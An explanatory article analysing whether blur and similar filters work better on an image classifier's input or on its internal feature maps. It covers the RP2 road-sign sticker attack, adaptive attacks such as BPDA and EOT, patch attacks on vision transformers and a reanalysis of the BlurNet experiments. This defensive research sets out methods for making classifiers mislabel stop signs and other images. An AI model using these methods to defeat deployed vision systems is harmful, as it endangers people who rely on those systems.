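# Filtering the Input or the Feature Maps as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks

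## The two places for a filter and the attacks it must stop

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so that a neural network mislabels it, although a person would still recognize what it shows. The alteration may be a faint pattern over the whole picture or a few stickers on a stop sign. Some defenses try to remove the alteration with a filter, an operation such as a blur that changes the data before the network processes it further. An input-level filter acts on the pixels before the first layer, while a feature-level filter acts on feature maps, the grids of numbers that a layer inside the network computes from the pixels. Moving a filter from one place to the other often takes only a line or two of code, but it changes what the filter removes and what an informed attacker must do to defeat it.

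### From pixels to feature maps

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* works through an image of 6 × 8 pixels in which every row looks like this, with 1 for white and 0 for black:

1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1

The kernel is one pixel high and two wide, with weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbor. It fits into seven positions along the row and gives:

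0 1 0 0 0 −1 0

The 1 marks the step from white to black, and the −1 marks the step back to white. Six such rows make up one feature map. A real layer has many kernels, and each produces its own map, called a channel. Training sets the kernels' weights. The convolution is usually followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. Here it deletes the second edge and leaves 0 1 0 0 0 0 0.

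Stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. A stride of two gives the same result as a stride of one with every other output thrown away (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). In the row above, a stride of two would keep the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers, which are all zero, so both edges would be lost.

Each number in the map depends on two pixels, which are its receptive field. A number in a second layer with the same kernel width would depend on three. With 3 × 3 kernels and a stride of one, a cell depends on 3 × 3 pixels after one layer and on 5 × 5 after two. The ReLU does not enlarge the receptive field because it acts on each number separately, so *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) treats it as an operation with a kernel of size one.

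Now suppose an attacker turns the fourth pixel white. The row becomes 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1, and the map after the ReLU becomes 0 1 0 1 0 0 0, with an edge that the clean image did not have. A defender could apply the simplest blur, which averages each neighboring pair. Blurring the pixels first gives a final row of ½ 0 0 ½ 0 0, while blurring after the ReLU gives ½ ½ ½ ½ 0 0. Without the ReLU, the two results would be identical away from the image border, because the order of two convolutions with a stride of one does not matter there. The place of a blur matters because of the ReLU and, in real networks, also the stride. In this toy row, neither place is better, because the altered pixel shifts two of the six final numbers by a half in both cases.

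### Small changes everywhere, large changes in one spot

Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns norm-bounded perturbations. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard attack as a search among all images less than a distance ε from the original for the one to which the classifier gives the highest probability of a chosen wrong class. The usual distance is the largest change to any single color value. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) uses the common limit of 8/255, which lets each color value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Attackers typically run projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps along the gradient of the classifier's loss and brings the image back within the permitted range after each step.

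A patch attack, by contrast, changes only one region of the image. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker can place this region anywhere and give its pixels any values, with only its size limited. The paper's standard test case is a square covering 2% of the image. Someone can print such a patch and stick it on an object, but cannot do the same with a faint pattern that covers the whole scene, including the sky.

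The difference between norm-bounded and patch attacks matters for filters that repair a value from its neighbors. Under a norm-bounded attack, every neighbor is slightly wrong. A patch attack leaves most of the image untouched, but a pixel in the middle of a large sticker is surrounded by other sticker pixels, so a narrow blur has no clean pixels to average in.

### The RP2 attack on road signs

Several of the experiments on filter placement use one particular sticker attack, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed it to make a classifier mislabel a real stop sign from many distances and angles. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

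λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS(δ) + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t ) ]

M is the mask, a grid of ones where the stickers go and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it confines δ to the sign. The first term penalizes large perturbations, with a weight λ. NPS, the non-printability score, compares the colors in δ with a list of printable colors, and a color on the list adds nothing to the score. Minimizing the last term pushes the classifier f toward the target label t, for example "Speed Limit 45". J is the loss of f with respect to t, and E is its average over many views xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in each view. Some views are photographs taken at different distances and angles, and others come from software that crops the sign or changes its brightness.

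The position of the stickers affects the result, so the attack runs twice. The first run lets δ cover the whole sign but uses the L1 norm, which favors changing few pixels. Those pixels show where the classifier is weakest. The second run places the mask on those spots and uses the L2 norm. With black and white stickers, Eykholt and colleagues obtained the target label in all of their laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car.

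RP2 fits the definition of a patch only loosely, since its mask may hold several separate rectangles, and a proof that covers one patch does not automatically cover it. Studies also run different versions of RP2. The 2024 traffic-sign study had to use the published sticker positions for stop signs because the code that finds the positions is not public. *BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019), which put one blur at both depths, gives the objective for a single view, without the average. Newer attacks of this type, such as the one in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), do not need stickers designed for each kind of sign.

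### What the attacker knows

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another, usually without access to the second. A query-based attacker sends images to the defended model, observes its outputs, and adjusts the perturbation by trial and error. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients. The meaning of "black-box" varies between papers. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reserve it for an attacker who sees only outputs, whereas Raju and Lipasti apply it to a transfer attack that sends no queries.

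An adaptive attack is designed with the defense in mind. A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive, because an attacker who knows every parameter may still run a standard algorithm that the filter happens to disrupt. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls non-adaptive tests "of very limited utility" and finds no justification for assuming that an attacker is unaware of the defense. After working through thirteen published defenses, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defense.

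For a blur the adaptation is easy. A blur is itself a convolution, so the gradient passes straight through it and the attacker just treats it as one more layer. Other filters give no useful gradient. Rounding each pixel to one of a few levels, for instance, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, deal with such cases by Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real filter g and the network f. On the way back, when computing the gradient, the attacker pretends that g returned its input unchanged:

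∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), taken at z = g(x)

The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still finds an adversarial example. If the filter's output stays close to its input, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. Otherwise, the attacker replaces the filter with a similar smooth function on the backward pass only. The method applies to any layer of a network, so it also works against filters on feature maps.

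*advertorch v0.1* (2019), a software library of attacks, made BPDA easy to use by reducing it to a one-line wrapper around the defense. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) still uses it to attack purifiers that rely on a diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise step by step. Exact gradients exist for these purifiers, but computing them takes so much time and memory that the attacker uses BPDA instead.

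Random filters pose a different problem for the attacker, because the gradient changes with every draw. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by drawing several samples of the randomness at each step and averaging their gradients. Athalye and colleagues introduced EOT in 2017 for physical objects, where the randomness came from viewpoint, lighting and camera noise. The classifier labeled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. RP2 also averages over views for this purpose. Against a random filter, the attacker averages over the filter's own noise, wherever it enters the network, and each sample requires extra passes through the network.

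An evaluation that skips these steps can make a defense look strong when the attack has merely stalled. The 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients lists symptoms of this problem. One is that a transfer or query-based attack beats the white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Another is that an attack succeeds less than 100% of the time even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

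### Five operations, each at two depths

The operations that defenders use fall into five groups, and nothing ties any of them to one depth.

| Operation | On the pixels | On the feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | A blur averages neighboring pixels | The same blur averages neighboring cells within each channel |
| Adding noise | The defense adds random values to the image | The defense adds random values to a layer's output |
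| Learned denoising | A trained network rebuilds the image, as in Defense-GAN | A trained block inside the classifier rebuilds the maps, as in Fortified Networks |
| Clipping | A limit cuts off extreme pixel values | A limit cuts off unusually large activations |
| Masking | A blank shape covers part of the picture | Zeros replace part of the map |

Clipping is better suited to feature maps than to pixels. Pixel values are already bounded, and a black and white sticker stays within those bounds, so a pixel limit tight enough to restrain the sticker also reduces the contrast of the real image. The output of a ReLU has no upper bound, and a limit there can remove values that clean images rarely produce. Masking can be used in either place. Xiang and colleagues treat its depth as a tunable setting and can apply the same masking procedure to the image or to the maps of a chosen layer.

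### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Clean accuracy, the network's accuracy on unaltered images, has to be checked first because a filter can stop any attack by destroying the image. Raju and Lipasti count an attack as successful when it changes the network's prediction, so a network that answered "stop sign" to everything would have an attack success rate of zero. If one placement has both a lower attack success rate and lower clean accuracy, its filter may be better or may only be stronger. Adjusting the strength of each filter until both versions lose the same amount of clean accuracy solves this problem.

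Kernel size is a poor measure of a filter's strength across depths. A 5 × 5 blur on the input covers 5 × 5 pixels, but after a layer with 3 × 3 kernels and a stride of two, each output of the same blur depends on 11 × 11 input pixels. An experiment that compares 5 × 5 filters at these two depths should therefore report their spans in input pixels, so that readers can see the difference in width.

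Training can also hide the effect of placement. A defender can add a filter to a finished network, or train the network with the filter in place so that the later layers adjust to it. If only one of the two placements gets this extra training, any gain may come from the new weights rather than from the filter's placement. The problem is worse when the training includes adversarial examples, because adversarial training is itself a defense.

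The attacker must know as much about one version as about the other. A perturbation computed on the unfiltered network tests whether the filter disturbs a fixed pattern, and the result may reverse once the attacker can compute gradients through the filter. Adaptive attacks need so much tuning for each defense that their code can't be identical, but they should have the same limit on the perturbation and use a similar number of gradient steps and, for random filters, samples per step.

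## How far a local perturbation spreads through the layers

Against a patch attack, an input-level filter only has to repair the pixels that the patch covers. A feature-level filter has to repair a larger share of its data, because the patch can change any feature-map cell whose receptive field it overlaps.

### Counting the corrupted cells

Take one side of the image and number its pixels from 0. Let p be the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the stride, which after several layers means the distance in pixels between the receptive fields of neighboring cells. Cell i depends on the pixels from i·s to i·s + r − 1, and the patch occupies the pixels from a to a + p − 1. The two ranges overlap when

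a − r + 1 ≤ i·s ≤ a + p − 1

There are p + r − 1 whole numbers in this range, and i·s has to be one of them. Since i·s is always a multiple of s, the patch can corrupt at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

cells per side, where the brackets mean rounding up. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, reached the same formula from the other direction. They looked for the widest patch that touches n receptive fields but not n + 1, found p = n·s − r + 1, and solved for n. The toy row in the previous section agrees with it. One altered pixel, with r = 2 and s = 1, changed two numbers in the map before the ReLU.

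Both r and s can be calculated from the layers' kernel widths and strides. According to *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, r starts at 1, and each layer adds its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, begins with a 7 × 7 convolution of stride 2, so r = 7 and s = 2. The next layer is max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each 3 × 3 window and also has a stride of 2, so r = 7 + 2·2 = 11 and s = 4. By the last convolutional layer, r is 483 and s is 32.

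The table applies the formula to a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image. BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3 × 3 kernels with 1 × 1 kernels to keep the receptive field small. The number in its name is r, and its stride is 8.

| Location | r | s | Corrupted cells | All cells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 | 1 | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | 2.0% |
| After the 7 × 7 convolution | 7 | 2 | 19 × 19 | 112 × 112 | 2.9% |
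| After the max pooling | 11 | 4 | 11 × 11 | 56 × 56 | 3.9% |
| BagNet-17, last map | 17 | 8 | 6 × 6 | 26 × 26 | 5.3% |
| BagNet-33, last map | 33 | 8 | 8 × 8 | 24 × 24 | 11% |
| ResNet-50, last map | 483 | 32 | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 | 100% |

The share of the map that a patch can corrupt depends mainly on the receptive field. The stride has little effect, since it shrinks the corrupted region and the whole map by about the same factor. Raju and Lipasti put their blur after the first layer, arguing that the perturbation is still local there, which is true for a first layer like the one in the table. In the last map of ResNet-50, the patch can affect every cell, so a filter there has no cell that is sure to be clean.

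The formula describes the worst position of the patch. In VGG-16, whose final 7 × 7 map has r = 212 and s = 32, a 32 × 32 patch in the middle of the image touches the receptive fields of all 49 cells, but the same patch in a corner touches only 16. For a sticker attack such as RP2, the formula applies to each sticker separately. Two stickers are certain to leave a clean cell between them if the gap is at least r + s − 1 pixels wide, which is 8 pixels after the 7 × 7 convolution. A norm-bounded perturbation can corrupt every cell at any depth.

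Keeping r small throughout a network may reduce accuracy. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* compared well-known classifiers and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of receptive field size. Those networks also differ in depth and design, so the comparison does not prove that larger receptive fields caused the gain.

### Reach and influence

The formula counts every cell that a patch can change, however slightly, but the changes are unequal. In a stack of convolutions with kernels three wide, all weights equal to one, and no ReLU, the influence of each input pixel on one output cell is the number of paths between them. After two layers the counts are 1 2 3 2 1. After three layers they are 1 3 6 7 6 3 1, so the pixel in the middle has seven times the influence of a pixel at the edge.

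Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that these counts approach a bell curve as the stack gets deeper. For n layers with kernels k wide, its standard deviation is

√( n(k² − 1)/12 )

The effective receptive field is the region where pixels have a non-negligible influence. With kernels three wide, five layers have a receptive field of 11 pixels and an effective one of about 7, measured as two standard deviations on either side of the center. The receptive field and effective receptive field are 41 and about 15 pixels for 20 layers, and 161 and about 29 for 80 layers. Quadrupling the depth roughly quadruples the receptive field but only doubles the effective one.

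The proof covers simplified networks, so Luo and colleagues also measured real ones. In networks with random weights, the effective width grew as the depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Strides and training both widened it considerably. A network for labeling street scenes had a receptive field of 505 × 505 pixels. Its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards, or about 7% of the full receptive field's area.

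For a patch, it is more natural to trace influence forward, from one pixel to the cells it affects. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, call these cells the projective field. When every layer has the same uniform filter and a stride of one, a pixel's influence diffuses outward, and *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) shows that its width grows as the square root of the number of layers. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) measures the spread by brightening one input and averaging every unit's distance from it, weighted by how much the unit changes. In the three-layer stack above, this average is 1.1 cells, although the pixel affects cells up to three away.

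These results are a guide to a patch's influence, but they don't give an upper bound on it. Luo and colleagues measured influence by the derivative, which describes the response to a very small change, whereas a patch may turn black pixels white. In a network with ReLUs, a change that large can activate units that were at zero, opening paths that the derivative at the clean image misses. A proof of robustness therefore has to use the full receptive field.

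Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues measured what a real patch does to ResNet-50, where it can reach every cell of the last map. They ran the final classification layer on each cell separately to get one local prediction per cell. The patch covered 3% of the pixels, and they kept the best attack from five random positions. On ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, the share of correct local predictions fell from 40.1% to 15.6%. On ImageNette, a subset with ten easy classes, it fell from 84.7% to 43.6%, and on the small images of CIFAR-10 from 73.0% to 33.0%. So the patch removed about half to three fifths of the correct local predictions, even though it could reach all of them.

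The network still misclassified at least 95% of the images in each dataset. ResNet-50 averages over the cells, and the patch produced a few extremely large values for the wrong class that outweighed the rest. A filter on these maps has to deal with those few cells first, because weakening the mild changes elsewhere would do little good if the extreme values got through.

### One attention layer is enough to reach every token

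The patch needs many layers to reach every cell in a convolutional network, but only one in a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares, each 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. The formula still applies at this point, with r = s = 16, so a 32 × 32 patch corrupts at most 3 × 3 of the 196 tokens.

The attention layer then mixes the tokens. From each token i it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of them lists of numbers. The output for token i is

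oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the weight aᵢⱼ is large when the query of token i matches the key of token j. An exponential is never zero, so every output contains some of every value, including the corrupted ones.

If all 196 tokens match equally well, each has a weight of 1/196, or 0.5%, and one corrupted token has little influence. But the attacker controls the token's key as well as its value. Raising one token's score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d to 10 above the others multiplies its exponential by about 22,000. Its weight becomes 22,026/(22,026 + 195), or 99%, which leaves about 1% for the other 195 tokens combined.

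In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) built an attack on this weakness. They found that the queries and keys can form two distant clusters, so that moving a single key toward the queries can make it the best match for most of them. Ordinary PGD tends to miss this change because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore added an objective that directly rewards a high score for the patch's key. With white-box access and a fixed patch covering 0.5% of the image, about the area of one token, they reduced a ViT's accuracy on ImageNet to as little as 0%. A transformer defense tested only against ordinary PGD may therefore look stronger than it is.

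*STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes the same mechanism for the class token, an extra token that the network uses to predict the label. But a perturbation in a transformer can reach a token without affecting it much. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that adversarial effects in one ViT stayed localized in layers 0 to 2 and became large in layers 9 to 11.

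Wide attention may also make a network safer. *PatchGuard* (2025), an anomaly detector that shares its name with the 2020 defense, grouped brain scans by how many tokens each token drew on and found that scans with wider attention were harder to attack. Its derivation suggests that restricting attention to a few tokens makes a network more vulnerable, and it compares such attention to a convolutional network with small receptive fields. But the derivation measures a perturbation by its overall size and does not separately consider an attacker who fully controls one token. The attack by Lovisotto and colleagues works by narrowing attention so that nearly all the weight falls on the patch. The two results are compatible if wide attention dilutes small errors spread over many tokens but lets a patch draw most of the attention to itself.

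Local attention limits how many tokens a patch can corrupt. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues divided the tokens into fixed, non-overlapping groups and computed attention only within each group, so a corrupted token cannot affect any other group. Adding more of these layers does not widen the receptive field, whereas adding convolutions does. By the formula, a 32 × 32 patch corrupts at most 16 of the 196 tokens (8%) with groups of 2 × 2 tokens, 42 (21%) with groups of one full column, and 56 (29%) with groups of two columns. After a global attention layer, by contrast, every token that a blur averages may contain traces of the patch.

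### When moving a blur changes nothing

Since a blur is itself a convolution, one can work out exactly what changes when it moves behind a layer. Let w be the weights of a layer with a stride of one, b the weights of the blur, and x the row of pixels. Blurring the layer's output gives

z[i] = Σₙ b[n] Σₘ w[m] x[i + n + m]

Blurring the pixels first gives

z[i] = Σₘ w[m] Σₙ b[n] x[i + m + n]

Both sums contain the same terms, added in a different order. In their proof, Luo and colleagues use the equivalent fact that a Fourier transform turns convolutions into multiplications.

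For the attacked toy row, 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1, subtracting neighbors and then averaging pairs gives ½ 0 0 ½ −½ −½. Averaging first and then subtracting gives the same row, as does a single convolution with the weights ½, 0 and −½.

The result carries over to color images if every channel gets the same blur. It also holds when the layer adds a constant to each map, called a bias, as layers usually do, because a blur whose weights sum to one leaves a constant unchanged. The borders are an exception because many networks surround the image with zeros so that the kernel fits at the edge. Averaging three pixels at the edge of a white image then gives ⅔ instead of 1, and the next layer may respond to this gray rim as if it were an edge in the scene. A blur after the layer does not create that rim, although its own input is also padded with zeros. The difference affects only a narrow band along the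 border.

A 5 × 5 blur on the pixels is therefore the same defense as a 5 × 5 blur between a stride-one convolution and its ReLU. If an experiment found a large difference between them, border effects or a mistake would probably explain it.

### Stride stretches the blur

If the layer has a stride of s, neighboring cells lie s pixels apart, and blurring its output gives

z[i] = Σₙ b[n] Σₘ w[m] x[s·i + s·n + m]

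This is what one would get by blurring the pixels with the weights b spread out at intervals of s, and then applying the layer. With five weights and a stride of two, the equivalent input blur is

b₀ 0 b₁ 0 b₂ 0 b₃ 0 b₄

A blur five cells wide, with cells two pixels apart, spans nine pixels but uses only five of them. In general, a blur k cells wide, with cells s pixels apart, spans (k − 1)s + 1 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the same span for dilated convolutions, which have such gaps by design.

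The longer span helps against a patch because the blur can bring in clean values from farther away. A 5 × 5 blur on the pixels includes at least one clean pixel for 23% of the 32 × 32 patch, the part within two pixels of its edge. After the 7 × 7 convolution with stride two, the same 5 × 5 blur includes at least one clean cell for 38% of the 19 × 19 corrupted cells. A 9 × 9 blur on the pixels also provides this advantage, without a filter inside the network. It has the same span as the 5 × 5 blur after the convolution and includes at least one clean pixel for 44% of the patch.

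The gaps are a weakness against fine patterns. Suppose the clean row is a uniform gray of ½ and the attacker changes it to

1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0

A kernel that subtracts a pixel from its left-hand neighbor, with a stride of two, always lands on a 1 followed by a 0, so it outputs 1 1 1 1 where the clean row would give 0 0 0 0. Averaging neighboring cells of this output changes nothing, because they are all equal. Averaging neighboring pixels before the layer gives ½ everywhere, so the layer outputs zero and the attack is removed. The stride turns a rapid change into a constant, which a low-pass filter after the layer cannot separate from a real signal.

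### What the ReLU changes

The calculations so far assumed that only weighted sums came between the pixels and the blur. A defense that filters a layer's finished output usually applies the blur after the ReLU, and the order of these two steps can change the result. Suppose three neighboring cells have the responses 6, −6 and 0. If the blur comes first, it averages them to 0, and the ReLU leaves that unchanged. If the ReLU comes first, the responses become 6, 0 and 0, and their average is 2.

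Blurring after the ReLU never gives a smaller result than blurring before it, if the blur has no negative weights. The two results are equal when none of the responses is negative or none is positive. They differ when positive and negative responses lie close together, which is common in maps that respond to edges. For instance, a thin dark line on a light background produces a positive response on one side and a negative response on the other.

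Blurring before the ReLU helps the defender if a thin strip of tape caused the 6 and the −6, because it removes the attack completely, while blurring after the ReLU leaves a third of the peak. But if the line was part of a letter on a road sign, blurring before the ReLU erases something the classifier may need.

Applying the ReLU before the blur limits one kind of damage. Suppose the clean responses are 2, 2 and 2, and a sticker lowers the middle one to −10. If the blur comes first, the average is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so one corrupted cell cancels the evidence from two clean neighbors. If the ReLU comes first, the responses become 2, 0 and 2, and their average is 1.33. A corrupted cell can then lower the average no more than a zero would, though it can still raise it without limit.

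### Where an advantage could come from

If a linear blur works better on feature maps than on the input, the reason must be its longer span, the nonlinearity before it, filters that differ between channels, or training.

Filters that differ between channels are hard to reproduce by filtering the input image. In a layer with, for example, 64 channels, a defender could strongly blur the channels that respond to fine texture and blur the others only a little. Doing the same at the input would take 64 differently blurred copies of the image. The fixed blur that Raju and Lipasti tested applies the same standard kernel to every channel, so it does not have this advantage. They also trained a version with separately learned filter weights for each channel.

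Training can make a separate filter unnecessary. A convolution three cells wide followed by a blur five cells wide is equivalent to one convolution seven cells wide, as long as the stride is one and no ReLU comes between them. A first layer with wide enough kernels could therefore learn to blur by itself. One of Raju and Lipasti's defenses uses this idea in place of a filter. It penalizes differences between neighboring cells in the first layer's maps during training, so the layer learns weights that produce smoother maps. Comparing such a network with one that has a fixed blur on its input therefore mixes the effect of where the smoothing happens with the effect of training.

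An experiment could separate the effect of the ReLU from that of the blur's span by applying the equivalent blur, with gaps between its weights, to the input. With a fixed blur and an otherwise unchanged network, both versions would then apply the same weights at the same distances, so any remaining difference, apart from border effects, would come from the ReLU.

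## The same blur on the input and on the first layer's feature maps

BlurNet is the most direct test of whether a blur works better on the feature maps than on the pixels. Raju and Lipasti inserted a standard blur either before or after the first layer of a trained road-sign classifier and tested both versions against the same sticker attacks. A 5 × 5 blur on the maps stopped most of the attacks that got past a 5 × 5 blur on the pixels. But the first layer very probably has a stride of two, in which case the blur on the maps spanned nine input pixels, while the blur on the input spanned only five.

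The experiment reuses most of the setup of the RP2 study. The dataset, LISA, contains 47 kinds of U.S. road signs, many of them rare, and Raju and Lipasti kept the 18 most common. Their classifier has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it labels 91% of the test images correctly. For the attack, they used 40 stop-sign images and the sticker positions that Eykholt and colleagues had published. Raju and Lipasti could not regenerate the positions because the original mask had been drawn by hand after the first run of the attack. They added the stickers digitally rather than printing them.

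The width of a blur on the maps depends on the first layer's stride, which Raju and Lipasti do not give. But Eykholt and colleagues took the architecture, called LISA-CNN, from the software library CleverHans, and CleverHans' *mnist_tutorial_tf.py* defines a network with the same sequence of layers:

| Convolutional layer | Kernel | Stride | Receptive field | Distance between neighboring cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
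| First | 8 × 8 | 2 | 8 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Second | 6 × 6 | 2 | 18 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Third | 5 × 5 | 1 | 34 pixels | 4 pixels |

The last two columns follow from the kernels and strides. The file builds this network for handwritten digits, so the road-sign version may differ in details. But the code fits Raju and Lipasti's remark that "non-unit convolution strides and/or max-pooling layers" break up the receptive fields in the upper layers. The code has no max pooling, so of these two causes only the strides apply here.

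### The frequency analysis

The case for filtering the maps began with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each, called the spectrum. Slow waves describe broad areas of similar brightness, and fast waves describe edges and fine detail. Raju and Lipasti saw no significant difference between the spectra of a clean stop sign and one with stickers, and they called filtering the input "a questionable defense". In the first layer's maps, however, the stickers caused spikes in the spectrum. The attack had added fast waves, and a 5 × 5 blur removed most of them. Some slow waves from the attack remained, but they were much weaker than the spikes.

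This comparison favored the maps. For the maps, Raju and Lipasti plotted the difference between the clean and attacked spectra, whereas for the pixels they judged two whole spectra by eye. The stickers would also stand out more in the maps even if a blur worked equally well in both places. Take a row of bright pixels with a thin strip of dark tape:

5 5 5 1 5 5 5

A kernel that subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbor gives:

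0 0 4 −4 0 0

The feature map contains only the tape, not the brightness of the sign, so the tape dominates the map's spectrum. In the pixels, the sign's low frequencies are much stronger than the tape. But the tape is no easier to blur away in the map, because blurring before or after the layer gives the same result when there is no stride or ReLU in between.

A stride of two makes the spectrum of the feature maps harder to interpret, because some of the low frequencies left after the blur may have been high frequencies in the input image.

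Raju and Lipasti also tried blurs in higher layers and found that they reduced accuracy, though they give no figures. They attribute this to the low-pass filter removing information that the network uses, since the high frequencies in the second layer's maps of a clean stop sign were almost as strong as the low ones. They add that a filter is hard to justify where receptive fields are wide, because neighboring cells no longer correspond to clearly separate places in the image.

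The strides offer a simpler explanation for the lost accuracy. If the network matches the CleverHans code, a 3 × 3 blur on the second layer's maps spans nine input pixels, the same as a 5 × 5 blur on the first layer's maps. A 5 × 5 blur on the second layer's maps spans 17. For a 28 × 28 image, the default size in the code, those maps have only 5 × 5 cells, so a 5 × 5 blur centered on the middle cell would average the whole map. A blur that wide would probably hurt accuracy at any depth. Testing whether the second layer's maps are especially fragile would require comparing a blur on them with an equally wide blur on the input.

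### The transfer test

Raju and Lipasti computed the stickers by running RP2 for 300 steps on the unfiltered network, then ran the attacked images through the same network with a blur inserted. The percentages below are theirs. The counts assume that they used all 40 images, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for the attack success rate.

| Blur | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Successful attacks out of 40 | 95% interval |
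|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 36 | 77–96% |
| 3 × 3 on the input | 100% | 87.5% | 35 | 74–95% |
| 5 × 5 on the input | 100% | 67.5% | 27 | 52–80% |
| 3 × 3 on the first layer's maps | 100% | 65% | 26 | 50–78% |
| 5 × 5 on the first layer's maps | 87.5% | 17.5% | 7 | 9–32% |

Blurring the feature maps worked better than blurring the input at both kernel sizes. The gap is 20 images for the 5 × 5 blurs, far more than chance would explain, and nine images for the 3 × 3 blurs, which could more easily be due to chance. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because they treat the images as independent, even though all 40 show the same kind of sign with stickers in the same positions.

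The 5 × 5 blur on the maps was the only blur that reduced clean accuracy, from 100% (40 images) to 87.5% (35 images). This could make the defense look better than it is, because an attack counts as a failure if the stickers don't change the network's prediction, even when the blur had already made that prediction wrong. But even if this happened with all five mislabeled images, the network would still have labeled 28 of the 40 attacked images correctly. With the 5 × 5 blur on the pixels, it got 13 right, so the lost accuracy can explain only a small part of the gap.

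A bigger problem is that the test contains only stop signs. A blur that made the network more likely to label any sign a stop sign would improve both columns of the table, even though the network would misclassify more of the other signs. Raju and Lipasti do not report how the fixed blurs affected the other 17 classes, so the filters' effect on overall accuracy is unknown.

In other respects, the comparison was fair. Both versions used the same underlying network and were tested against the same stickers, and neither was trained with its filter in place. The stickers were computed without any blur, so the attack was not tailored to either filter.

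### Comparing blurs of equal width

Raju and Lipasti conclude that a blur on the input removes less of the perturbation than a blur of similar window size on the feature maps. However, they measure window size in cells, and with a stride of two, adjacent cells on the maps are two input pixels apart.

The table below sorts the filters by their span in pixels. The spread is the standard deviation of the blur's weights along one side, which is s√((k² − 1)/12) for k equal weights placed s pixels apart. Raju and Lipasti say only that they used "standard blur kernels", so the equal weights are an assumption. The comparison combines their results with the strides in the CleverHans code and does not appear in their paper.

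| Blur | Span | Spread | Successful attacks out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 on the input | 3 pixels | 0.8 pixels | 35 |
| 5 × 5 on the input | 5 pixels | 1.4 pixels | 27 |
| 3 × 3 on the maps | 5 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 26 |
| 5 × 5 on the maps | 9 pixels | 2.8 pixels | 7 |
| 9 × 9 on the input | 9 pixels | 2.6 pixels | not tested |

The two blurs that span five pixels differ by only one image in the number of successful attacks. Across all four blurs, this number falls as the width grows, and knowing whether a blur is applied to the input or the maps barely improves a prediction based on width. The 5 × 5 blur on the maps has a large advantage, but there is no input blur of the same width to compare it with.

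Placement may still matter. With 40 images, the near tie is compatible with a difference of perhaps 20 percentage points in either direction. The 9 × 9 blur on the input might have stopped fewer attacks than the 5 × 5 blur on the maps, or reduced accuracy more, though the published numbers give no good reason to expect either. Testing this would take little computation, because a fixed blur needs no training. If a 9 × 9 blur on the input let through about seven attacks and mislabeled about five clean images, there would be no reason to put the filter inside this network.

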